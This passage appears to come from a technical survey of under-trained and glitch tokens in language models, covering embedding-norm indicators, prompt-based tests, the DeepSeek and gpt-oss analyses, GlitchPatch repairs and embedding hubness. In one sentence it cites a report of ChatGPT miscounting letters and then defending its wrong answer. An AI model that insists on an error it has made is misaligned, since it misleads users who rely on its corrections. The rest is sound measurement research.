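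" SolidGoldMagikarp" shows the same problem in a single token. The tests confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. They confirmed " TheNitrome" in GPT-2, though OpenWebText contains neither token. OpenAI's own data may have contained " SolidGoldMagikarp", or GPT-2 may be able to repeat some tokens it never trained on. So a token's absence from the confirmed list doesn't show that the model trained on it.

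The indicators can also reveal untrained tokens that would be hard to guess from the vocabulary alone. In GPT-2, almost all ASCII control characters appear untrained, including the tab and the carriage return, which are common in files. OpenAI probably removed or converted these characters before training, but a user's text may still contain them.

### From "trained or not" to "how much"

Because the indicators correlate with token counts, a token's norm might be used to estimate its frequency. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 256 single-byte tokens in four recent models. It compared their norms with how often each byte occurs, as estimated from 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages.

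The method distinguished trained tokens from untrained ones very well. Valid UTF-8 can never contain 13 of the byte values, and exactly those 13 had norms far below the rest in all four models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the padding rows have a median norm of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. The text sample contained no examples of three rare but valid bytes, but their norms show that the models had trained on them.

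Frequency estimates were much less reliable. In Qwen3.8-27B the norm rises with frequency until a token makes up about one in 10,000 of the text, and then falls. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same vocabulary, it starts falling at about one in 100,000. The same norm can therefore belong to a rare token or a very common one. For the median valid non-ASCII byte, the estimate from the norm was 11% below the corpus figure in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and about four times too low in Qwen3.8-27B. In the other two models, where these bytes are on the falling part of the curve, it was 50 to 60 times too low. (The corpus figures are also estimates, because the developers have not published their data.)

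Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, had already noticed that some very frequent tokens in a small translation model have short embeddings. They suggested that appearing in so many contexts makes these tokens' embeddings less specific. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the short embeddings to a pull towards the average direction of the embeddings. Neither group tested its explanation, but an investigator can avoid mistaking a frequent token for an untrained one by checking whether a token with a short embedding is common in ordinary text.

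### Where the indicators fail

The norm indicator depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo had none, so the norms of unseen tokens didn't shrink, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings instead. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay affected only the weights in use at each step, so the rows of absent tokens stayed at their starting values. These values weren't close to zero, but they were low enough to make the tokens good candidates. The survey by Liu and colleagues therefore lists no near-zero tokens for GPT-NeoX, although Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in it. OLMo 2 excludes embeddings from decay, and Liu and colleagues recommend this as the default, so the near-zero cluster may become less common.

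Decay also shrinks rows that were once trained. With the settings in the earlier example, the row of a token that is common for the first 10,000 steps and then disappears will lose about 93% of its norm by step 100,000. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports a milder case. The developers added Indian-language tokens to an existing model and set the gradients of the old rows to zero to protect them, but weight decay still changed those rows by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The training loss looked normal, but the model's English scores fell to near-random levels. The developers then saved the old rows before each step and restored them afterwards.

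The input and output embeddings give different results for control tokens that occur only in the input. A start-of-text marker is in every document, but the model is never trained to predict it. Its input embedding therefore has a normal length, while training updates its output embedding in the same way as that of a token absent from the data. Jamba's start marker is the clearest example. Someone who checked only its output embedding would wrongly conclude that the model had never trained on it.

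The reference tokens can be misleading too. MiniCPM5-2B has 478 reserved tokens whose input embeddings are exactly zero and whose output embeddings are all identical. Training would not produce this from random starting values, so the developers presumably overwrote the rows. The 13 impossible bytes in the same model have norms between 0.03 and 0.33. Trained bytes have norms above 0.78, but the impossible bytes might still seem slightly trained when compared with a baseline of zero.

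### What the gpt-oss embeddings show

OpenAI's vocabulary contains Chinese gambling and pornographic phrases, but this alone doesn't show whether the company trained its models on them. An analysis published in September 2025 looked for evidence in the weights of the gpt-oss models, which are public, unlike GPT-5's.

The analysis began with the norm of every row in the embedding table. About 936 rows formed a separate group with norms around 2, while the longest rows had norms above 240. The low-norm group consists of reserved control tokens, 13 single bytes and one strange byte sequence (entry 20,373). The bytes include all 11 values from 245 to 255, which never occur in valid UTF-8 text, so the low-norm rows are very likely the untrained ones.

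The analysis assumed that weight decay had reduced the norms of these rows, and suggested that someone who knew the learning rate could estimate the number of training steps from those norms. Readers objected that this would require separate input and output tables and weight decay on the embeddings, and that nobody had checked either condition. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) indirectly shows that the tables are separate. It lists 201,088 tokens, 2,880 components per vector, and 1.16 billion embedding parameters. One table would have only 0.58 billion parameters, so there must be two.

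The model card does not give the optimizer, the learning rate or the decay, so a norm of 2 has more than one explanation. A random row of 2,880 components with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a norm of about $53.7\sigma$. The untouched rows would therefore have a norm of about 2 today if $\sigma$ was 0.037 and there was no decay, or if $\sigma$ was 1 and decay removed 96% of the length. This means the norm can't be used to estimate the number of steps. Identifying the untouched rows is safer, because rows without gradients would have similar norms in either case.

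The long rows are harder to explain. Among English tokens, the longest belong to " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7) and "ocode" (235.1), the last probably because " pseudocode" splits into " pseud" and "ocode". "Moreover" and " thereby" are also near the top. Many of these words are typical of step-by-step reasoning, especially about code. The analysis offered two possible reasons. Training on coding problems might have come last, with decay slightly shrinking the other rows, or the updates for reasoning words might have been unusually large. The drift in the Nemotron case shows that a later training stage can shrink unused rows, but there is no direct evidence that this happened in gpt-oss.

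The longest rows outside English, with norms of about 200, are those for Chinese spam phrases and for words in languages such as Abkhaz. If the model had never trained on these tokens, their norms should be near 2, like those of the reserved tokens. The analysis checked this by asking GPT-5 about entry 162,657, which roughly means "watch explicit videos for free". GPT-5 correctly identified the text as Chinese and related to watching something, and it could name some of the characters.

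A larger test used the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms. GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both gpt-oss models each had four attempts to translate every token and name its language. The published table lists 49 tokens. GPT-5 was right every time for 18 of them and wrong every time for 19. All five models failed every attempt for 11. Anthropic's Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases can be translated.

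The correct answers are good evidence that the model saw these phrases in training. When a phrase reaches the model as one token, the model has no access to its characters, so it can hardly translate the phrase unless training connected that token to its meaning. At least some text containing these phrases must have survived OpenAI's filtering. But this doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the websites themselves, because the phrases also occur on GitHub, in spam repositories and in lists of strings for moderators to block. The number of GitHub search results for a token had a rank correlation of 0.448 with the number of correct answers. This is consistent with GitHub being a source, but a phrase with many results there may simply be common across the internet, a caveat given in the analysis.

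The failures are harder to interpret. The analysis concluded that the unrecognised tokens were unlikely to have been in the training data. But in gpt-oss, their rows are about 100 times as long as the rows that training left untouched, which suggests that they were in that model's data. A model could train on a phrase in long lists of spam without learning what it means. The tokens may also have occurred in the data for gpt-oss but not for GPT-5, whose norms nobody outside OpenAI can measure.

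One commenter objected more generally that an embedding's norm reflects many factors, and that only removing or changing the embedding would show what it does. The results from the Qwen models support the first point, since the relation between norm and frequency changed even between two models with the same vocabulary. The objection applies most strongly to the claims about reasoning words, where the norm is the only evidence. For the Chinese phrases, the translations are separate evidence, but the test included only tokens with high norms. Without asking the same questions about Chinese tokens with ordinary norms, we can't tell whether the model is more or less likely to understand a token with a high norm.

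## Testing a token with prompts

A model's weights can suggest that it hardly trained on a token, but an investigator has to run the model to see what it does when the token appears in a text. Prompts also work on models whose weights are secret. For example, Land and Bartolo found that the API model Mistral Medium couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This fits a leak suggesting that Mistral built the model from Llama 2 70B.

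### What each test can show

Researchers usually test a token by asking a model to repeat it, spell it, count its characters, translate it or use it in a sentence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, ran three of these tests on seven chat models, covering 182,517 entries from three vocabularies. They asked each model to repeat the string, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length. To discourage refusals, they wrote the start of the answer into the prompt ("Of course! Here is the repeated string:"). They classed a token as a glitch token if it failed any of the three tests, and collected 7,895.

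A repetition test measures a token's effect on the model's output. To pass, the model has to distinguish the token from others when reading it and then write the same string. It doesn't have to write the same token, because it can build the string from smaller ones. Land and Bartolo's check is stricter because it uses the probability of the token itself. A failure can come from either the reading or the writing. Vicuna, a model based on Llama, repeated "Longrightarrow" as "consequently". The string is the LaTeX command for an arrow that means "implies", so the model had evidently learned something about the token's meaning even though it failed the test.

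Asking a model to spell a token is a more direct test of content, since the model must have learned the token's letters in training. Llama 2 13B spelled "marzo", the Italian and Spanish word for March, as "m-a-r-c-h-o". It seems to have mixed in the English word, which it could do only if it had learned what "marzo" means. Other errors come from the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y" and Vicuna spelled "doesn" as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n", probably because the prompt mentioned hyphens.

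Counting is the weakest of these tests. A wrong count alone doesn't show that a token is unusual, because models also miscount familiar strings. Llama 2 13B gave the length of "findViewById", a common function name in Android code, as 11 instead of 12. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the e's in a word and then defends its answer.

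A correct translation is good evidence that the model has learned a token's meaning, as with the Chinese phrases in gpt-oss. Asking the model to use the token in a sentence is less informative, because it can write a grammatical sentence around a string whose meaning it has not learned. *GlitchPatch* uses harder versions of this test. In one, the model answers a question about something whose name contains the token. In another, it completes a function that uses the token as an identifier.

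### Choosing controls

A token's failure is informative only if comparable ordinary tokens pass the same prompts. The comparison tokens should have the same length and script as the tested token, come from the same kind of text, and start with a space only if it does. Reserved tokens that the model never trained on are also useful, since they show how the model responds when a token gives it no information.

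The best control is the same text split into different tokens. Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. When they wrote "The Nitrome", the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered correctly. When they left out the space, the tokenizer produced the single token " TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes.

Several wordings are necessary because any one of them can cause its own errors, as the hyphens did. Repeated runs matter as well, but they need some randomness. Li and colleagues ran every prompt five times at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely next token. Five such runs give nearly the same answer five times. With random sampling, repeated runs measure how often a token fails, though a handful is not enough. If a token passes all $n$ runs, the highest failure rate still compatible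 with that at the usual 95% level is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 45% for five runs and 14% for twenty.

### The search of DeepSeek's vocabulary

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes a search that took about a day and found the " Nameeee" token in DeepSeek's models. The author extracted the 128,000 entries of the V3 tokenizer, removed those with nonstandard characters, and sent each of the remaining 70,698 to V3 through its API in two prompts. Both prompts put the token in quotation marks, and one asked the model to repeat it while the other asked the model to say it exactly as written. A script saved every reply that didn't match. The author then discarded trivial differences by hand, such as added backslashes, changed spacing and refusals to repeat slurs, and explored the rest with further prompts to V3 and to R1, the reasoning version of the same model.

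The filter removed more than it needed to. The author thought most of the discarded entries were characters cut in half, but a reader pointed out that most of these entries decode normally. Tokenizers of this kind store each byte as a visible stand-in character, so even ordinary Chinese looks broken until it is decoded. For example, "ä¸į", which the author lists as undecodable, is the Chinese word for "not". The search therefore covered only 55% of the vocabulary and left out the Chinese tokens, even though the model was trained on a large amount of Chinese.

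The strings that the model wrote in place of the token varied widely:

| Token | What the model wrote instead |
|---|---|
| "CHANTABILITY" | "MERCHANTABILITY" |
| "reeNode" | "TreeNode" |
| "everydaycalculation" | "percentcalc", "FractionCal", "VisualFractions" |
| "kasarangang" | words starting with K, "°C", "temperature" |
| " Nameeee" | an arrow, an emoji of a speaking head, "MR" |
| "referentziak" | a word that suits the context, nothing, or the previous word again |

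### Which substitutes carry information

The model fails to repeat "CHANTABILITY" but still identifies it correctly in its reply. This fragment hardly ever appeared in the training data without "MER" in front. Given "everydaycalculation", the model responds with the names of other tools for teaching arithmetic, so it seems to have learned the topic but not the exact string.

"kasarangang" means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. The author suspects that the model associates it with temperature because Cebuano Wikipedia often uses it to describe climates. A related fragment, "asarangang", leads to words starting with A, such as "Angstrom" and "angle", which suggests that the embeddings contain information about a token's first letter. But the author noticed this pattern by eye and didn't count how often other tokens lead to words starting with A.

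In other cases, the answer comes from the rest of the prompt. When asked who "John Nameeee" is, the model wrote about John McCain or John the Baptist. When asked for " Nameeee" plus " Nameeee", it wrote "one plus one" or "¼ plus ¼". The words "John" and "plus" are enough to explain these replies. Similarly, R1 normally couldn't identify the control token that ends its reasoning when the token appeared in a prompt. It could do so after V3, which reads the token as ordinary text, had discussed it earlier in the same conversation.

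To separate the two cases, an investigator can put a token $r$ that the model never trained on into the same sentence. For a substitute $s$, a token $t$ and a context $c$, the comparison is

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid t,c)}{P(s\mid r,c)}$$

As an invented example, suppose the model writes "McCain" after "John" 20% of the time, both with " Nameeee" and with a reserved token. The logarithm of the ratio is zero, so " Nameeee" contributed nothing. If "kasarangang" leads to "°C" 10% of the time and the reserved token does so 0.1% of the time, the value is about 4.6. A high value in several unrelated sentences would be good evidence of content. The search didn't include this comparison, but one reason to add it is that the search found "Gitas" and "►▼" as substitutes for several unrelated tokens, so we can learn little about any of those tokens from these strings.

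Some substitutes have two possible explanations. The model read "FullEDMFunc" as "FullMesh" or "FullMoon", keeping the first four letters. The vocabulary has a single token for the whole string, and if the model received that token, its embedding must include something about "Full". But the tokenizer may have split the string into "Full" and "EDMFunc" in that prompt, in which case the model just copied the first part. Tokenizing the prompt would show which tokens the model received.

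### How the definition sets the number of glitch tokens

Land and Bartolo typically confirm between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. *GlitchPatch*, published in October 2026, labels 17.17% of the Llama-3.1-8B vocabulary as glitch tokens. Most of the difference comes from the definition. *GlitchPatch* uses the same three tests as Li and colleagues, with one prompt for each, and again a single failure is enough. It also reports how many tokens fail when some of the tests are left out:

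| Model | A token counts if | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Land and Bartolo) | its probability stays below 1% on every repetition prompt | 556 | 0.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (*GlitchPatch*) | the model repeats it wrongly | 11,733 | 9.15% |
| | the model repeats or spells it wrongly | 16,579 | 12.93% |
| | the model repeats, spells or counts it wrongly | 22,026 | 17.17% |
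| Qwen3.8-27B (*GlitchPatch*) | the model repeats it wrongly | 16,884 | 6.80% |
| | the model repeats or spells it wrongly | 23,706 | 9.55% |
| | the model repeats, spells or counts it wrongly | 29,451 | 11.86% |

The two Llama models share a vocabulary, yet *GlitchPatch* finds 21 times as many failures as Land and Bartolo with repetition alone. The difference in thresholds probably matters more than Land and Bartolo's decision to check only the most suspect 2% of tokens, since that shortlist included nearly all the failures in OLMo. If a model gives the right token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 40%, the token fails *GlitchPatch*'s test but easily passes Land and Bartolo's. *GlitchPatch* also includes tokens that hold only part of a character, for which it can ask the model to list the bytes. Land and Bartolo leave these out because they are unsuitable for prompts.

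With more tests, more ordinary tokens also fail at least one by chance. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 3% of ordinary tokens in each test, and these mistakes are independent. Then $1 - 0.97^3$, or 8.7%, of ordinary tokens would fail at least one of three tests. That would be about 11,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary.

*GlitchPatch* argues that failures to count are mostly specific to the token, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length test. But the tokens that pass may be shorter or more common, and a comparison of two models with the same vocabulary suggests that a model's general ability matters a lot. Llama-3.1-70B fails to repeat 10,049 tokens, 14% fewer than the 11,733 that the 8B version fails to repeat. The number of tokens that fail only the length test is 56% lower in the 70B version, at 2,390 compared with 5,447.

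The broad definition also includes many common tokens. Li and colleagues counted each model's glitch tokens in Alpaca-52k, a dataset of instructions and answers, and Vicuna's made up 6.68% of all the tokens. Tokens a model has hardly seen can't be that frequent in ordinary English text. The list also varies between related models. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 share 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of only 34%.

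The broad definition is still useful to a developer who wants to know which identifiers a model might garble and should therefore count every failure, whatever its cause. But an investigator can't treat a token's inclusion in a list of such failures as evidence that the model never trained on it.

### Repairing a token by splitting it

*GlitchPatch* uses its list to attempt repairs without changing the model, by giving it the same text as a different sequence of tokens. The simplest way is to delete the merge that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves its two parents separate. Doing this for every glitch token at once fixed 37% of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke so many ordinary tokens that the total number of failures rose in both models. For example, Qwen's tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", so deleting the merge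 for "rastructure" split the longer word into three pieces, and the model then failed on it.

*GlitchPatch* therefore leaves the tokenizer alone and swaps token numbers after it has run:

1. It finds the ways to build the glitch token's bytes from tokens that passed all three tests. These can be any such tokens, including ones that have no part in the original merges.
2. It ranks the sequences using the failure rates of their parts and keeps the best eight.
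3. It tries each of these in full prompts, discards any that fail one of three basic checks, and scores the rest on twelve other prompts.
4. It tests the winner on four further prompts and stores the replacement only if the model passes all of them.

The score for replacing token $g$ with sequence $p$ is

$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

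where $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of failed prompts that now pass, $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number of passed prompts that now fail, $m_+$ is how many passed originally, and $\Delta$ is how many tokens the replacement adds. The score has to exceed 0.05. Suppose a token passes 4 of the 12 prompts, and a split into three pieces fixes 6 of the other 8. Its score is $0.5 - 0.005 = 0.495$. If the same split also breaks one of the four that passed, it loses another 0.5 and *GlitchPatch* rejects it.

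Across ten models, the method repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens and reduced the share of the vocabulary that failed from 14.88% to 2.27%. Ordinary tokens keep their IDs, so the method can't break them. About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens have no alternative sequence, mostly because they are single bytes or very short pieces.

A repair leaves the text, the question and the model's weights the same, so a successful one shows that the failure depends on how the model handles that one token, not on the string being offensive or too hard. Choosing the best of eight candidates might produce some repairs by luck, but the separate prompts guard against this. *GlitchPatch* stored a replacement for 89.2% of Qwen's glitch tokens, and 87.5% passed the final tests, so nearly all the stored replacements worked on new wordings.

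However, a repair doesn't show that the model was under-trained on the token. Splitting a string into smaller pieces makes its letters easier to recover, which would help with spelling and counting even if the token was well trained. This explanation is weaker for repetition, where the repair rate is almost as high, at 82% on average. Splitting can also cause failures. When *GlitchPatch* deleted the merges for the whole list, 9.7% of Llama's ordinary tokens and 6.5% of Qwen's began to fail. So if changing the tokens changes the result, the tokenization matters, but the reason could be poor training, hidden spelling or an awkward combination of pieces.

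The repairs also help measure a token's effect on other text. *GlitchPatch* had another model write passages containing glitch tokens and measured how well the tested model predicted the 32 tokens after each one. Its prediction loss on those tokens was 3.8% lower with the replacements. In a separate test on five models, the replacements raised accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8% on answering questions about named things, copying whole sentences and completing code. Before the repair, 70.7% of the sampled tokens had failed at least one of these tasks. That failure rate is hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary tokens, but the improvement doesn't need that baseline because it compares each string with itself before and after the repair.

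### Reports of glitch tokens in newer models

*GlitchPatch* says in its introduction that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5. Its source for GPT-5, the analysis of the gpt-oss embeddings, tested particular vocabulary entries, but its sources for the other two models are much weaker.

For GPT-6, it cites a bug report on OpenAI's forum titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". Such a loop doesn't imply a glitch token. DeepSeek's models, for example, can repeat endlessly in conversations without glitch tokens.

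*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 responded to a whole prompt, which consisted of the words "see the below" and a dash on the next line. Claude often responded with text that looked like a message from a user, apparently because it was continuing an unfinished prompt. *What Claude Saw Below* also describes the trick as leaving a thought unfinished for the model to complete. Variants such as "see the story below" worked too, so the trick doesn't depend on a particular opaque token. The behaviour was hard to reproduce. One reader got it about 70% of the time after changing the form of the dash, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website and then succeeded through the API.

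These citations don't show whether either model has glitch tokens. The evidence for recent models comes from *GlitchPatch*'s own tests on open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4.

### Prompts that don't contain the token

Quotation marks can change how a tokenizer splits a string. DeepSeek's vocabulary has a single token for "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT", but after an opening quotation mark the tokenizer joins the mark to the underscore and splits the rest into "POST", "SU" and "PERSCRIPT". Both prompts in the DeepSeek search used quotation marks, so they never tested this token. A reader who noticed the problem reported that the model always took "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" to be "^", a symbol people often type to mark a superscript, so the substitute clearly carries information.

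Spaces cause the same trouble. DeepSeek's chat website removes them from the start and end of a message, so a user can send " Nameeee" on its own only through the API. In another case, a user tested whether text-davinci-003's odd replies to " SolidGoldMagikarp" depended on the tokenization. Without the leading space, the name splits into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp", and the model answered "solid sectarian". To see if "GoldMagikarp" was responsible, the user asked the model to repeat it, which it did correctly. But this prompt had a space before "Gold", and the vocabulary entry has none, so the model never received the token. The reply "solid sectarian" is what we'd expect if the model copied "Solid" and misread "GoldMagikarp".

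Testers can confirm that a prompt contains the token by tokenizing the complete prompt, including any template that a chat service adds, and looking for the token's number in the result. Users of a closed model can do this only if the developer has published the tokenizer, and they may not be able to see the template.

### Misleading scores and unstable replies

Even with the right token in the prompt, exact matching can count harmless differences as failures. Land and Bartolo warn that models often return a token without its leading space, and that a model with a strong bias towards English may keep translating a foreign word when asked to repeat it, though the translation shows that it understood the token. Exact matching also counts refusals as failures. Li and colleagues treated GPT-4's refusal to repeat a slur as a symptom of a glitch token, whereas the DeepSeek search discarded such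 replies. Saving the full replies lets researchers separate these cases later.

Some tokens that pass the test still cause errors in normal use, because Land and Bartolo's prompts repeat each token several times to make it as easy as possible to produce.

Single replies are unreliable. During the DeepSeek search, the token "Espesye" once produced a very strange output that the author could never reproduce. Li and colleagues recorded "Distribute" as text-davinci-003's reply to " SolidGoldMagikarp", but the user who tested the tokenization got "disperse" from the same model. The 2023 thread had attributed "disperse" to text-davinci-002, so a single reply can't reliably distinguish the two models.

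An experiment on the smallest GPT-2 had a more basic flaw. It tested whether glitch tokens do more harm in complex tasks than in simple ones. In the complex task, the model had to follow a written instruction to repeat a string, which was worded 12 different ways. It succeeded 34% of the time with ordinary tokens and 16% with glitch tokens. In the simple task, the prompt repeated a random sequence of tokens several times, and the model had to continue the pattern. It scored 91% with ordinary tokens and 90% with glitch tokens. The results seemed to support the idea, but the author called the evidence weak because there were only two tasks and no objective measure of their complexity.

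The author later found a mistake in the code. In the simple task, the "glitch" condition had used ordinary tokens, so both scores measured the same thing and were almost equal. After running the experiments again with the right tokens, the author found no clear difference between the tasks and withdrew the claim. Running 1,000 trials per experiment didn't help, because every trial of the simple task had the same fault. Printing the token numbers from a few trials would have revealed it.

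## Reading meaning from neighbours and clusters

When a model can't repeat a token, the string it writes instead is indirect evidence of what the token's embedding contains. If the weights are public, an investigator can also find which other tokens have similar embeddings. An unfamiliar token whose nearest neighbours are all names of fish is probably related to fish. But neighbour lists are easy to misread, because some tokens are close to almost every other token.

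### Making a neighbour list

The procedure has four steps, and each involves a choice:

1. Choose a table. Two input embeddings tend to be similar if the model treats the tokens alike when reading them, and two output embeddings if it predicts the tokens in similar places. A tied model has one table for both, which mostly reflects the output side.
2. Decide whether to centre the table by subtracting the centroid, the average of all embeddings, from every row.
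3. Choose a measure. Euclidean distance depends on both length and direction, while cosine similarity depends only on direction. The dot product favours long vectors.
4. List the ten or so nearest tokens and look for what they have in common.

An investigator can group the whole vocabulary with k-means instead of listing neighbours. The algorithm starts with $k$ arbitrary centres, assigns each token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

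Centring moves every point by the same amount, so it doesn't change Euclidean distances or k-means clusters. But it does change the angles between vectors, which can completely reorder a list of neighbours ranked by cosine similarity.

### How clustering led to the glitch tokens

In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins ran k-means on the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. Most clusters made sense, and different random starting points gave similar results. They expected the token nearest to the centre of each cluster to be typical of the group, but they kept finding the same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", which usually weren't in the cluster.

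This can happen because averaging cancels out whatever the members of a cluster don't share. Suppose each member has a squared distance of 1 from the centroid, with 0.2 from a part that all members share and 0.8 from a part of its own. The cluster's centre is then $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ from each member but $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ from the centroid, so a token at the centroid is about twice as close to the centre as any member is. That token can still belong to a different cluster whose centre is even closer, and the odd tokens tended to form a few clusters of their own.

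Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings. Quemy (2026) later measured the embeddings in the smallest GPT-2 and reported in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* that the shortest ones mostly belong to frequent tokens.

Their next guess, that the odd tokens were closest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, was right for two of the three models they examined. These are the Euclidean distances for about 20 tokens at the relevant end of each ranking:

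| Model | Tables | Position of the odd tokens | Their distance from the centroid | Average token's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | one | nearest | 1.53–1.54 | 3.39 |
| GPT-J | two | nearest | 0.062–0.064 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | one | farthest | 3.32–3.34 | 1.84 |

In GPT-2 XL, the tokens nearest to the centroid are common ones such as " It", "'re" and " That", so closeness to the centroid is not a general sign of a glitch token. In all three models, however, the odd tokens are at nearly the same distance from the centroid, as we'd expect if training had treated them all alike.

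In the smallest GPT-2, the tokens farthest from the centroid include "enegger", "theless" and "terday", the ends of "Schwarzenegger", "nevertheless" and "yesterday". The preceding text often makes such a fragment almost certain, and a long output embedding probably helps the model give it a very high probability. But "isSpecialOrderable" is also among the farthest tokens, while "quickShip", which comes from the same online shop, is among the nearest, so someone who looked only near the centroid would find "quickShip" and miss "isSpecialOrderable".

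### Tied embeddings or hubness?

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued that the clustering results came from GPT-2's tied embeddings. The model uses one table for both input and output, so a token absent from the training data has its row updated only through the output side. Nanda believed that GPT-3 has separate tables and expected its input embeddings to look quite different. Testing this would require an untied model with GPT-2's vocabulary, and he didn't know of one.

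Tying the input and output embeddings is neither necessary nor sufficient for odd tokens to lie near the centroid. GPT-J doesn't tie them and its odd tokens are near the centroid, while GPT-2 XL ties them and has the opposite pattern. Nanda's account of what happens in a tied model to the row of a token absent from the training data is still sound, but it doesn't predict where the row will end up relative to the centroid. In GPT-J, weight decay may have shrunk these rows towards zero, which would put them near the centroid if the centroid is also close to zero. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the rows had stayed close to their random starting values, and that the models differed because their developers chose different starting values. GPT-3's embeddings aren't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check them.

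Other readers thought the phenomenon was just hubness, a known effect in which a few points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Music retrieval researchers, for example, had struggled to explain why a Joni Mitchell recording turned up in so many searches.

A token with a very short embedding can become a hub. Suppose that ordinary tokens have embeddings of length 1 and that one token has an embedding of length 0.1. Unrelated tokens have nearly perpendicular embeddings, so two ordinary ones are about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, but the short one is only about $\sqrt{1 + 0.01} \approx 1.005$ from each of them. Even two related ordinary tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.3 are farther apart, at $\sqrt{2 - 0.6} \approx 1.18$. They would need a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to be closer to each other than to the short token.

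Hubness nearly led Rumbelow and Watkins to a false conclusion. When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat glitch tokens, they estimated that about 15% of its many thousands of replies contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the models can repeat without trouble. GPT-3's embeddings are not public, so they looked up the tokens nearest to " newcom" by cosine similarity in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The lists were full of glitch tokens, which seemed to confirm a special connection, but almost any other token gave a similar list. GPT-2 and GPT-J also didn't produce " newcom" when prompted with glitch tokens, so the fragment's role in GPT-3 is still unexplained.

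Hubness explains why the same tokens kept appearing next to unrelated clusters, but we still need the evidence about training to explain why these particular strings became hubs and why models fail to repeat them.

### Can a model ever write a token near the centroid?

A token's position could also cause its failure directly. Suppose that a token's output embedding lies between other tokens' embeddings, so that it is a weighted average of them:

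$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

If a token's output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, and the scores have no separate bias term, then its score for any final vector $x$ is the same weighted average of those tokens' scores. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the model can never rank that token first. A token exactly at the centroid would be such an average, which could explain why models seem unable to write the tokens found there.

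Trying many random directions for $x$ and recording which tokens ever come first is a poor test in a space with so many dimensions, because it can miss tokens that come first in some directions. For example, suppose 50,000 tokens have embeddings of length 1 in random directions in 768 dimensions, and one more token has an embedding of length 0.5. If $x$ is also random and has length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, the best of the 50,000 scores is usually around 4.2, while the short token's score has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it would come first less than once in a trillion tries. But if $x$ points along the short token's own embedding, that token scores 13.9 and easily beats the rest.

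Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022, *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*) search for a hidden state $x$ that gives a token the highest score, starting from the token's own output embedding. If another token scores higher there, they reflect $x$ across the boundary between the two tokens and try again. If the search reaches its step limit, they use a linear program that either finds a suitable $x$ or proves that none exists, in which case the token is interior. They found no interior tokens in seven language models, but 13 of 143 translation models had some, mostly rare and noisy entries.

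A single prompt shows that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is not interior in GPT-2. A reader used an automatic search to change about 10% of the words in a text and got the model to predict the token with a probability above 99%. The search did this by inserting " SolidGoldMagikarp" wherever it could. GPT-2's trouble with the token must therefore have another cause.

### Hubs in newer models

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, measured hubness in the output embeddings of five models. They listed each token's ten nearest neighbours and counted how many lists each token was in. The average is always ten, but the most extreme token in each model was in thousands of lists when they used Euclidean distance:

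| Model | Most lists containing one token (Euclidean) | Most lists containing one token (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 7,010 | 480 |
| OLMo-7B | 16,758 | 153 |
| Mistral-7B | 15,492 | 5,908 |
| OPT-6.7B | 49,567 | 17,868 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75,630 | 9,633 |

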